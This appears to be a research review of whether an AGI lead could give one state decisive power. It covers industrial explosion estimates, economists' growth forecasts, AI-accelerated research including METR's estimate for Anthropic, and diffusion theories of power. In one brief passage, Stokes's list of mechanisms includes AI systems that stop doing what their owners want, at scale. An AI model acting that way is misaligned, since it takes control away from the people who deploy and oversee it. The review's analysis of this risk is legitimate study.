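Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates rivals' ability to copy the leader. Spying, leaks and reverse engineering all happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal pace, a product that took a rival a year to understand would be long obsolete by the time the rival could copy it. Kokotajlo also expects leaks to become rarer, because AI systems in a data centre would do the secret work, leaving few people to bribe or recruit. On this view, even a small country with a lead of years, or perhaps only months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

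Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo had been imagining rivals without comparable AI, whereas Davidson assumed they would have somewhat weaker systems of their own or could rent the leader's. Davidson then accepted that a six-month lead could be a huge advantage in the middle of a fast intelligence explosion, perhaps like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think faster and better. But he argued that once software progress levelled off, the rivals would get AI about as good as the leader's, and they would still have time to catch up if building up industry took many more years.

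Kokotajlo replied that the intelligence explosion and the industrial build-up would overlap, so the leader would have more than half of the useful production before the others caught up in software. That requires extremely fast industrial growth. If a country's production doubles every year, it grows by only about 40% during a six-month lead. Even if everyone else stood still, its production would have to double about every four months to go from a quarter of the world's total to half in six months.

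RAND has run simulations to compare the view that rivals will eventually catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, with the view that AGI would let the leader entrench itself.

### How fast factories could multiply

Forethought and others use "industrial explosion" to mean a period in which robots and factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures it in physical output (such as manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure) rather than GDP. In the past, adding machines eventually stopped helping because there were too few people to run them, but robots that could replace those people would remove that limit. Growth would probably start slowly, since people would have to build the first capable robots.

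Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast this growth could be. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Making aluminium, for instance, takes ore, electricity and machinery, and each of those takes other goods to produce. Other tables list the equipment and buildings each industry has. Binder replaces workers with robots and chips, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that could grow fastest while supplying all of its own needs.

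Binder uses 2017 American data on 402 industries and finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. With construction time included, output would still double in well under two years. Making robots ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because robots and chips are a small fraction of what the economy would produce.

Such growth is possible mainly because of reinvestment. Today people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. An automated economy that invested only half of its output would still double every 20 months. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would slow growth only a little. Oil would run short, and an economy that also chose not to burn coal and gas would take closer to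 two years to double.

These rates apply once the economy is automated. Binder also models the transition, when machine tools and construction crews would be in short supply. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. A government watching for rapid industrial growth would therefore see several years of intense investment before total output rose sharply.

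Binder assumes no new technology, which makes the estimate cautious but also means that it doesn't directly support Davidson's argument. Binder calculates that if economies grow exponentially, doubling every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Once the follower's economy was doubling at the same rate, the leader's would stay four times as large. The ratio would keep rising only if a larger economy grew faster than a smaller one, for instance because it did more research or learned more from building more robots. That seems likely, and Binder expects new technology to transform production within a few doublings, but the tables cannot show how large the effect would be.

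Davidson calculated how quickly a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Suppose an AI company bought $1 trillion of it and kept a monopoly on advanced AI for another nine months. If its machines could copy themselves every month, its capital would grow to $512 trillion, more than everyone else's combined. Davidson at first doubted this would happen, having estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. In a later note, Davidson found it more plausible because AI might have designed much better robots by the end of an intelligence explosion.

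If factory output matters most, the country that leads in AI might not be the one that benefits. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. China already manufactures more than the United States, so Davidson's starting shares of world GDP probably overstate the American position.

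The podcast also connects growth with military power. It suggests that an economy twice the size of a rival's could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough to dominate the rival militarily. Binder argues more simply that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, and would need few workers to make them and ever fewer soldiers to use them. A country with a small population could then have a very large army. In both cases the lead comes from growth but would affect other states through military power, as in Aschenbrenner's account.

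### Resources in space

Davidson's second argument depends less on growth rates. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If technology made the rest usable, a country with only a temporary lead might take control of it and so have far more energy than all the others together. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, especially if the others foresaw what would happen and insisted on their shares. In that case the race into space would not change the balance of power.

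Space could make a temporary lead permanent. If one country reached 90% of world output because its technology was better, it would lose that lead once technology hit its limits and the others caught up. But if it had taken 90% of the solar system's resources in the meantime, it would keep its advantage even when everyone had the same technology.

Some evidence suggests that one country could get a head start in space. Pethokoukis (2026) notes in *SpaceX and the economics of space* that one American company launched more than 80% of the mass that reached orbit in 2025. In November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed on Forethought's podcast why SpaceX's Starship rocket could raise the American share of launch capacity to around 99%. They also listed possible first-mover advantages, such as scarce orbital slots, more practice, and materials that are already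 in space and so would not need to be launched from Earth. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites or striking launch sites.

Launching satellites is a very small step towards controlling the sun's energy, though. Even data centres in orbit, which would use the nearly constant sunlight there, depend on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 per kilogram, according to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*. Jordan Stone, who studies how AI will affect the space industry, suspects that whoever moves first in space would gain an advantage. But a commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubted that anyone could dominate space permanently, because it is hard to send power between planets and protect equipment from radiation. Another commenter, apparently Davidson, suggested that space may be unnecessary because there is so much room for growth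 on Earth.

### Why many economists expect slower growth

Most economists don't expect anything like this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compares forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in each group expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official forecasts. Economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the experts expected growth of only around 4% a year, which would double the economy in about 18 years.

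The main reason for such doubts is that an economy depends on many tasks, and the slowest of them can hold up the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. Suppose AI did a share s of the economy's work with infinite productivity while everything else stayed the same. In their model, output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

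The exponent depends on σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, no amount of one task fully replaces another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, automating a third of the economy (about half of what people are now paid to do) would raise total output by a little under a fifth. If σ were 0.75 instead, output would more than triple.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with automation and research speeding each other up. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The historical figures behind the simulations are rough, because they asked ChatGPT's research tool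 which tasks firms had automated and when.

Binder responds to the problem of weak links by arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers replaced by machines elsewhere could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The formula above leaves this out because it holds fixed the number of people doing the remaining tasks. Retraining everyone would take time, and some workers might never be good at the work. But a country that grew 20-fold while the others did not grow would go from a quarter of world output to almost 90%, so a bottleneck that appeared only then would come too late to help its rivals.

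Growth is slow in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, even though firms can move workers around, because the last tasks take decades to automate. Binder starts from an AI that can already do people's work at a competitive cost and infers that it could also run robots. The two results are compatible, and much of the disagreement is about how soon such an AI will exist and how quickly firms will build machines for it to control. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. An EA Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

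Some economists do think explosive growth could come soon. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback: progress in each field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years, the same mathematical endpoint as in Davidson's equation. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough, but Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will.

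Automating research may also matter less than automating production. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic theory on AI that can do essentially all work, conclude that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, but that automated research alone might not. If they are right, a country with excellent AI for research but few robots could make many discoveries without its economy growing faster than other countries'.

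AI could endanger the leader's rivals even if growth were slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link to do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to total output, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

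## The view that faster research and better intelligence would decide

Weapons and factories have to be designed before they are built, so some strategists look for a decisive advantage in how fast a state makes discoveries and how well it plans and understands its rivals. Pruet and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach, drawing partly on interviews with senior American security officials and scientists. They don't predict that any state will get a decisive advantage, and they think experts disagree so widely because nobody yet knows some basic technical facts about AI. Baker, writing as OpenAI's head of national security policy in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, calls that uncertainty itself a strategic risk. OpenAI sells AI and wants governments to work closely with AI companies, so it has an interest in governments taking the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously.

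### The case from history

Pruet and colleagues claim that general-purpose technologies and long-run changes in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. Besides the marine chronometer, they cite the electric telegraph, which let governments command distant armies in nearly real time by the middle of the nineteenth century. They also cite the historian Daniel Headrick on steamships and quinine. Steamships could carry troops up rivers, quinine protected the troops from malaria, and together they extended European military power into places it had not reached.

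Historians picked out these examples afterwards, however, and most took decades to have an effect. The atomic bomb is an obvious case of a weapon that changed the balance of power by itself. It also began with research, when two chemists in Berlin found the first evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany gained no lasting advantage from making the discovery first, because the chemists published their result and the United States, which had far more industry to spare, built the bomb.

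The scale of a country's research seems to matter over longer periods. Pruet and colleagues link American military dominance since 1945 to the resources that major advances required. In 2016 the United States spent about $78 billion on defence research and development, more than seven times the total for all other OECD countries combined. Pruet and colleagues think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. If AI can do much of the work of scientists, a government with access to the best systems could add research capacity comparable to what it already has without training more scientists.

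### Three pathways

The paper follows AI's influence on relations between states along three pathways, each with its own unanswered questions:

- **Force and deterrence.** When will AI speed up the sciences that matter to armed forces, and will it devise better strategies than people can?
- **Resources.** Will computing power decide how strong a country is, and how much of it does a country need?
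- **Understanding of rivals.** Can AI infer what a rival is hiding, forecast what the rival will do, and make discoveries that nobody outside can see?

A state that led in general abilities such as scientific research, planning and forecasting could use them to design a missile, find a substitute for a scarce metal or prepare for a negotiation. A lead in these abilities might therefore be worth more than a lead in any single weapon or industry.

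Better planning could help a state in almost any contest. Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably predict the consequences. Some moves are traps that look attractive until, say, the seventh decision. A side that can see eight decisions ahead could set such traps for a side that sees only five and would not recognise them in time. The advantage would arrive suddenly, once one side could see far enough ahead to spot the usual traps. But nobody has measured how far ahead any system can plan in a real war, where information is poor and the enemy lies. Weisiger's point about unpredictable opponents also applies here.

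The paper's question about resources is whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. A country that guessed wrong could spend enormous sums on data centres and fall behind one that invested in something else. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output of a given quality each country can sustain, and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country might own most of the world's AI chips and still be slow to use them in a crisis because thousands of businesses were already using them.

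### Submarines and a century of research

In the paper's main example, which is hypothetical, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress, so by 2040 sensing would reach the level planners had expected in 2130. The US Navy's next class of missile submarines, the Columbia class, is due to retire about fifty years before 2130, and in 2040 the last of its twelve boats would not yet have made its first deployment.

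Pruet and colleagues do not estimate how likely a tenfold speed-up is, and their conclusion depends heavily on it. If AI only doubled the pace, sensing technology in 2040 would be as advanced as planners had expected for 2050, which is well within the submarines' service life. The navy might need countermeasures, but its fleet would not be obsolete.

The example draws on real research. Scientists have long tried to use AI to pick out a submarine's faint magnetic signal from background noise. AI is also starting to look useful in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026. Such materials would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical outside a laboratory. But a submarine's magnetic signal weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive would work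 only about twice as far away. Searching an ocean would still take a great many detectors, or a different method of sensing.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, which Pruet wrote with two researchers at Los Alamos, describes defence planning and scientific progress as two clocks that used to keep time with each other. Changing a nuclear warhead even modestly typically takes a decade. Meanwhile, AI has already made some fields jump ahead of schedule:

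| Field | What AI achieved | When the earlier trend would have got there |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Predictions nearly as good as laboratory measurements | The 2070s |
| Weather simulation | A 45,000-fold speed-up | About 2045 |
| New materials | Nearly 400,000 stable inorganic compounds | After more than a century |

These examples show that a trend can break without much warning, but they make AI's contribution look somewhat larger than it was. AlphaFold, the protein system, learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. The 400,000 compounds are only predicted to be stable, and researchers still have to make each one and test whether it is useful.

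### Secrets, forecasts and unseen discoveries

Better intelligence could give a state an advantage even if its weapons and economy stayed the same. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will reduce how long governments can keep secrets, and they treat secrets about people differently from secrets about the physical world.

A cabinet's discussion of its war plans stays secret as long as nobody leaks it and people's behaviour is hard to predict. AI can already infer a surprising amount about behaviour from unprotected data. In the extreme case, it might reconstruct roughly what ministers said without any spying. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could locate American forces from patterns in how they operate.

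Technical secrets are also vulnerable because anyone clever enough can rediscover them. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a method that lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret for years until others invented it independently and published it. An AI might work out a weapon's principles in the same way, without a stolen blueprint. It might also break a rival's code, which would expose old messages as well as new ones, because states can store encrypted traffic until they are able to read it.

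Pruet and colleagues report that AI forecasts of world events have become about as accurate as those of experts. Such forecasts are useful to a government, but experts are often wrong about what other governments will do. A reconstruction of a secret meeting is also a guess, with no document to confirm it. A guess that was right 80% of the time could help a negotiator, but it would not be reliable enough for a general planning to destroy every one of a rival's missiles. A rival that knew about the method could also plant misleading patterns in its public data.

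The leader could also hide its discoveries more easily. Large research programmes used to need many people and a lot of equipment, and rivals could see some of both. An advance made inside a data centre might be invisible from outside. Each side might then lose secrets more easily but have more trouble detecting its rival's newest inventions. Knowing more would not necessarily make the leader cautious, since a state that thinks it understands its opponent may be more willing to risk war.

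Pat Fitch of Los Alamos expects something similar in business. A patent gives a company years of exclusive rights in exchange for disclosing its invention, and it may be worth less than a trade secret if AI can invent things and reverse-engineer products quickly. Companies would then publish less, and the patent route to lasting dominance that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would be weaker.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

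The best evidence that AI is accelerating any kind of research concerns AI research. It comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

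Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI development. METR tentatively attributes roughly four fifths of the present speed-up to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but Anthropic's staff described signs that it soon might.

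The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower. METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

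Those redactions are a small example of the unseen progress that Pruet and colleagues describe. The acceleration in Anthropic's progress is clear when its unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from a single jump. A foreign government without access to the unreleased models could have made the same mistake.

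Doubling the pace in about a year is a large change for one company, but it is far less than the tenfold increase in the submarine scenario. AI research is also unusually easy to speed up, because researchers can run most of their experiments on the same computers that run the AI.

### Mathematics and the other sciences

The most striking discoveries have come in mathematics. In August 2026, METR looked for changes in the pace of discovery in public records (*How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). It counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved that year with the help of AI, which is weak evidence of a faster pace. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra that turned out to be false in three or more dimensions. Solutions to a much longer list of problems, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, rose in 2026 with a surge credited to AI,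 but the dates of the solutions are only approximate. Mathematicians also posted about twice as many combinatorics papers in July as in January, though more papers need not mean more discoveries. Overall, METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated, by an amount that is hard to measure.

Even so, the Jacobian result means that AI can produce discoveries that the best human experts had failed to make for generations. Many sceptics doubted this as recently as 2025. Few of these results have an obvious military or industrial use, though the same ability could be valuable in codebreaking.

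The METR note also found that the discovery of software flaws had sped up sharply, but it found no such change in the public record of better algorithms. It followed seven long-running measures, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware and the speed of a commercial program for solving planning problems. By August, none showed a clear change of pace. This is puzzling, given how much AI companies say their models help them find efficiencies. The companies may be keeping those discoveries to themselves, or people may have spent far more money on using AI to look for software flaws than for better algorithms.

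Outside these fields, there is so far clearer evidence that AI saves scientists time than that it helps them discover more. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and they said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let someone do about a fifth more work. The savings are the scientists' own estimates, and most of the researchers behind the study work for Google, which sells such tools.

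*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) says that nearly half of the scientists in the same survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists also spent a lot of time checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from analysis and writing to physical experiments and validation. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet be very good at.

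Other studies are consistent with this. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT for science. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers on the preprint server where most mathematicians and physicists post their work. By June there were more papers, especially about AI, but each paper did not seem to contain more results.

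### Sciences that need laboratories

Mathematics contrasts with the rest of science because a computer can check a formal proof or test a software flaw within minutes, at almost no cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* compares the cost of human and AI ideas for breaking a code. Six experts who each cost $20,000 a month and together produce one promising idea a year would cost more than a million dollars per idea. The paper estimates that AI could generate and test a thousand such ideas for a few hundred dollars, or perhaps 30 cents each. AI would therefore be the cheaper way to search even if each of its ideas were three million times less likely to work than a human one.

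A thousand ideas from the same model may all share a blind spot, so real searches will do worse than this arithmetic suggests. A larger problem is that the argument only works when ideas are easy to check. The paper counts shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast to pierce armour) and the detection of undersea vehicles as problems of this kind. Simulations can narrow the choice in both cases, but a navy would still need to test a submarine detector at sea before relying on it.

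Most of the sciences that Pruet and colleagues list as strategically important need physical tests:

| Field | Possible effect | What a convincing test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Codebreaking | Reading or forging a rival's messages | A computer, in most cases |
| Stealth coatings | Aircraft and ships that are harder to detect | Samples, then trials on real vehicles |
| Undersea sensing | Finding missile submarines | Working sensors and trials at sea |
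| Energy storage | Drones that can stay out for longer | Batteries charged and discharged many times |
| Fusion power | Cheap energy for the whole economy | Large experimental reactors |

Suppose testing takes up half the time in a research project and AI can't shorten it. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast. The tenfold speed-up in the submarine scenario would be possible only if testing took up no more than a tenth of the original time. The same problem of weak links makes economists doubt explosive growth.

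However, AI could reduce the amount of testing needed. If it picked the right alloy on the second attempt when people would have needed fifty, the laboratory would run far fewer tests. Better simulations would replace some experiments, and a rich state could run many of the others at the same time. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of fitting the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, a tenfold speed-up. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about AI, think AI might instead slow science down by making better predictions from flawed theories, which would keep those theories in use for longer.

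If laboratories remain the bottleneck, a lead in AI-driven research would bring an advantage first in cyber operations, codebreaking and AI itself. In materials, energy and sensing, the advantage would depend on who had the most laboratories, test ranges and skilled technicians, which would support much of the economic view. A country with slightly worse AI but far more facilities might make more progress in these fields. Physical tests are also easier to detect than calculations, so a rival that missed a discovery in a data centre might still notice the sea trials that followed and have some time to respond.

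### The Genesis Mission

The US government is already trying to speed up research with AI. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and maintains the nuclear stockpile, to build a shared platform for AI research. The platform combines the laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, AI models trained on that data, and agents that can test hypotheses and automate research.

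Two weeks before the order, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* had called for a narrower version, an "AI Factory for Defense Science" that would try to find military breakthroughs before adversaries did. The paper said rivals were probably already running such searches on a large scale, or soon would be, but it presented this as a reasonable guess and gave no direct evidence. The Genesis Mission goes well beyond defence, with priorities that include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum science and semiconductors, so the same programme is supposed to make the country both richer and safer.

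The department signed agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific and technical challenges for the programme. The order set a 270-day deadline, which fell in August 2026, for demonstrating a first version of the platform on at least one challenge. Agreements and lists are easy to produce, and a harder test will be whether the laboratories solve any of the 26 challenges sooner than they would have without the programme.

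To address the laboratory bottleneck, the order told the department to review which robotic laboratories and production facilities could run experiments under AI direction. The department says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That would be a major achievement, but it is a fifth of the speed-up that Pruet and colleagues imagine for undersea sensing.

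## The view that wide adoption matters more than being first

A programme such as the Genesis Mission can produce discoveries, but they strengthen a country only once its firms and armed forces use them, which took decades with earlier technologies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, builds a theory around this delay. He argues that power shifts towards the state that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its own economy, whether or not it invented the technology. If he is right, the first state with AGI could fall behind a rival that got it later but used it more widely.

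### Three industrial revolutions

Ding attributes countries' rise mostly to "skill infrastructure", meaning the education and training that teach large numbers of people to adapt a new technology to their own line of work. He disputes the idea that countries rise by dominating a new, fast-growing industry, which political scientists call a leading sector. A government that believes this will fund the best laboratories, train star scientists and try to stop inventions from leaking abroad, whereas Ding would rather it trained many ordinary engineers.

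Ding thinks the spread of machines across many trades did more to make Britain the leader of the first industrial revolution than its strength in textiles and steam engines, which is the usual explanation. Britain had many mechanical and civil engineers, trade associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the chemical industry and had many of the best-known scientists, yet the United States became the productivity leader. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which one American industry after another adopted. He argues that even in chemistry, the Americans gained more by applying basic processes across many industries.

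In the third case, Japan failed to overtake the United States. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan to succeed. But computers spread faster and further through the American economy than through Japan's, including in service industries, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Computer science had by then become a standard university degree in the United States, which Ding sees as the modern counterpart of the mechanics' institute.

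These changes in rank were slow, and none gave any state a decisive strategic advantage. Even Britain, after leading the first revolution, produced only about 8% of world output in 1900. Someone who accepts Ding's theory and thinks AGI will behave like earlier technologies should expect economic leadership to shift over decades, and doubt that any state will be able to dictate to the others.

### Disputes over the cases

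Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate Jeffrey Ding's book with him in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Their sharpest dispute is about Japan. David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had far fewer people. He gives 1990s populations of 130 million for Japan and 350 million for the United States. The American figure is at least 70 million too high, but even with the correct figures, Japan would have needed about twice the American output per person to catch up.

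Ding replies that the challenge was real, since Japan's output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level in the early 1990s and its total output at 71%. These two figures can't have been measured the same way, because a country with half the population and 85% of the output per person has a little over 40% of the total output. The 71% probably reflects a very strong yen. By the lower figure, Japan's economy was never close to the size of America's, which supports Kang.

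Kang also blames Japan's reluctance to reform and points out that its economy grew by only about 1% a year between 1990 and 2019. This explanation may overlap with the one based on slow adoption, because a country that resists reform will probably also be slow to reorganise its offices around computers.

In the same debate, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether the countries that dominate an industry early are also the ones that spread the technology widely. If so, being first would help after all. They regard Japan as the best evidence against such a link, since it dominated several industries and still fell short. That evidence is much weaker if Japan fell short because of its size.

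They also complain that Ding identifies good skill infrastructure partly by its results. Ding concedes that he can't specify which institutions a country needs, because these have changed from night lectures to university degrees, but he says their function has stayed the same. Daniel Drezner makes the more practical objection that, if the lag is as long as Ding says, a change in which country leads begins decades before anyone can see it, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Ding answers that politicians can at least avoid policies that harm their own countries, such as turning away the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

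### Electricity and armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply the same idea to war. They chose electricity as their example because everyone agrees it was a general-purpose technology and because people often compare AI to it.

Many observers at the time expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. A magazine predicted in 1911 that by 1950 waves of electricity would destroy everything in their path for hundreds of miles. Rumours of a German "death ray" still worried the British Air Ministry in the 1930s, so it consulted the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He thought such a ray unlikely and recommended using radio to detect aircraft instead, which led to radar.

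Electricity gave armed forces many improvements, including searchlights, field telephones, radio, jamming, and guns that a single officer could aim and fire together. It also made factories more productive. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end, though cheap electricity was only one of the reasons.

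Ding and Dafoe date some of these changes to show how slowly they came:

| Use of electricity | First introduced | First used in war | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 | 1904–05 | 1914 |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 |
| Electric firing of guns in navies | Early 1870s | 1914–18 | 1914 |
| Electrically powered guns in armies | 1950s | 1960s | 1960s |

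The last row is weak evidence because its gun, the minigun of the Vietnam War, seems more like a separate invention than a late version of what navies were doing in 1914. The dates for radio are more convincing. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the Royal Navy had a patchy global network 26 years later, and the German air force was not fully equipped until 50 years after Hertz's demonstration. Not all of the delay was technical. The US Navy took about 15 years to integrate radio into its operations because senior officers, who had been masters of their own ships, saw it as a threat to their authority.

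Ding and Dafoe argue that commercial technologies favour armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them, whereas some scholars, including Drezner, had expected such technologies to spread quickly to weaker states and level the military balance. Russia, for example, was the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, and its military paid for electrical research and training, but it had few electrical engineers and imported its critical components. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans knew the Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

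Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any theory about electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare submarines, a narrower technology that appeared at about the same time, and find that Russia nearly kept up with Britain. This check is sensible but imperfect, because building 18 good submarines is a much smaller job than equipping and training an army of millions, and a poor country might manage the first and fail at the second whatever the technology. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case can't establish a general rule.

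Ding and Dafoe accept that a single weapon can matter. They count nuclear fission as a narrow technology with few military uses, one of which changed strategy completely. AGI could take decades to spread through armed forces and still help someone design a weapon of that kind in the meantime. So their history doesn't refute Mitre's idea of a wonder weapon, but it does show that people who predicted one from the last comparable technology were wrong for half a century, and that most of them overlooked radio.

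Ding and Dafoe used electricity's timeline to estimate that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledged that adoption may be getting faster.

### From capability to power

Two American think tanks published versions of this argument in the summer and autumn of 2026, both written with AGI or the AI race in mind. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers what it would do to the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes concludes that neither country would automatically gain dominance by building it. AGI would have to be good at particular valuable tasks, and cheaper than other ways of doing them, before it added to a state's wealth, power or influence. He describes five mechanisms through which it could shift the balance:

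1. faster economic growth and higher output;
2. more influence over the news and information that people around the world receive;
3. weapons and other military tools that did not exist before;
4. AI systems that stop doing what their owners want, on a large scale;
5. knock-on effects on politics.

The first three are the gains advocates of racing usually have in mind. The fourth would probably hurt the state that had deployed AGI most widely, and the fifth could too, if mass unemployment turned its citizens against one another. Stokes therefore wants Washington to prepare programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society. He also wants it to be ready to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which would make little sense if he thought being second was fatal.

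Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), breaks the path from better AI to a worthwhile result into stages. A state has to develop and deploy the AI, the AI has to provide a specific competitive advantage, and the state needs a "theory of victory", a plan for turning that advantage into success against an opponent who is trying to prevent it. For example, AI that lets an air force choose targets twice as fast gives it no advantage if it has already run short of missiles. Even with enough missiles, hitting more targets may not make the enemy give in.

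Lohn goes through eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from chess, athletics, finance and other fields, and finds that better AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive depending on the task. He expects some decisive advantages, but other bottlenecks and the adversary's countermeasures will limit their number, and one side's AI may not stay far enough ahead for long enough to produce them.

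Lohn's six theories of victory include dominance, where a state imposes its will on a weaker one; denial, where it stops an adversary from achieving its goals; and cooperation, where both sides gain. He thinks the United States has mainly pursued dominance in AI, along with denial through export controls on chips and protection of intellectual property. Export controls might slow a rival's programme even if the American lead were small, but dominance over a nuclear power would take an enormous lead, if it is possible at all.

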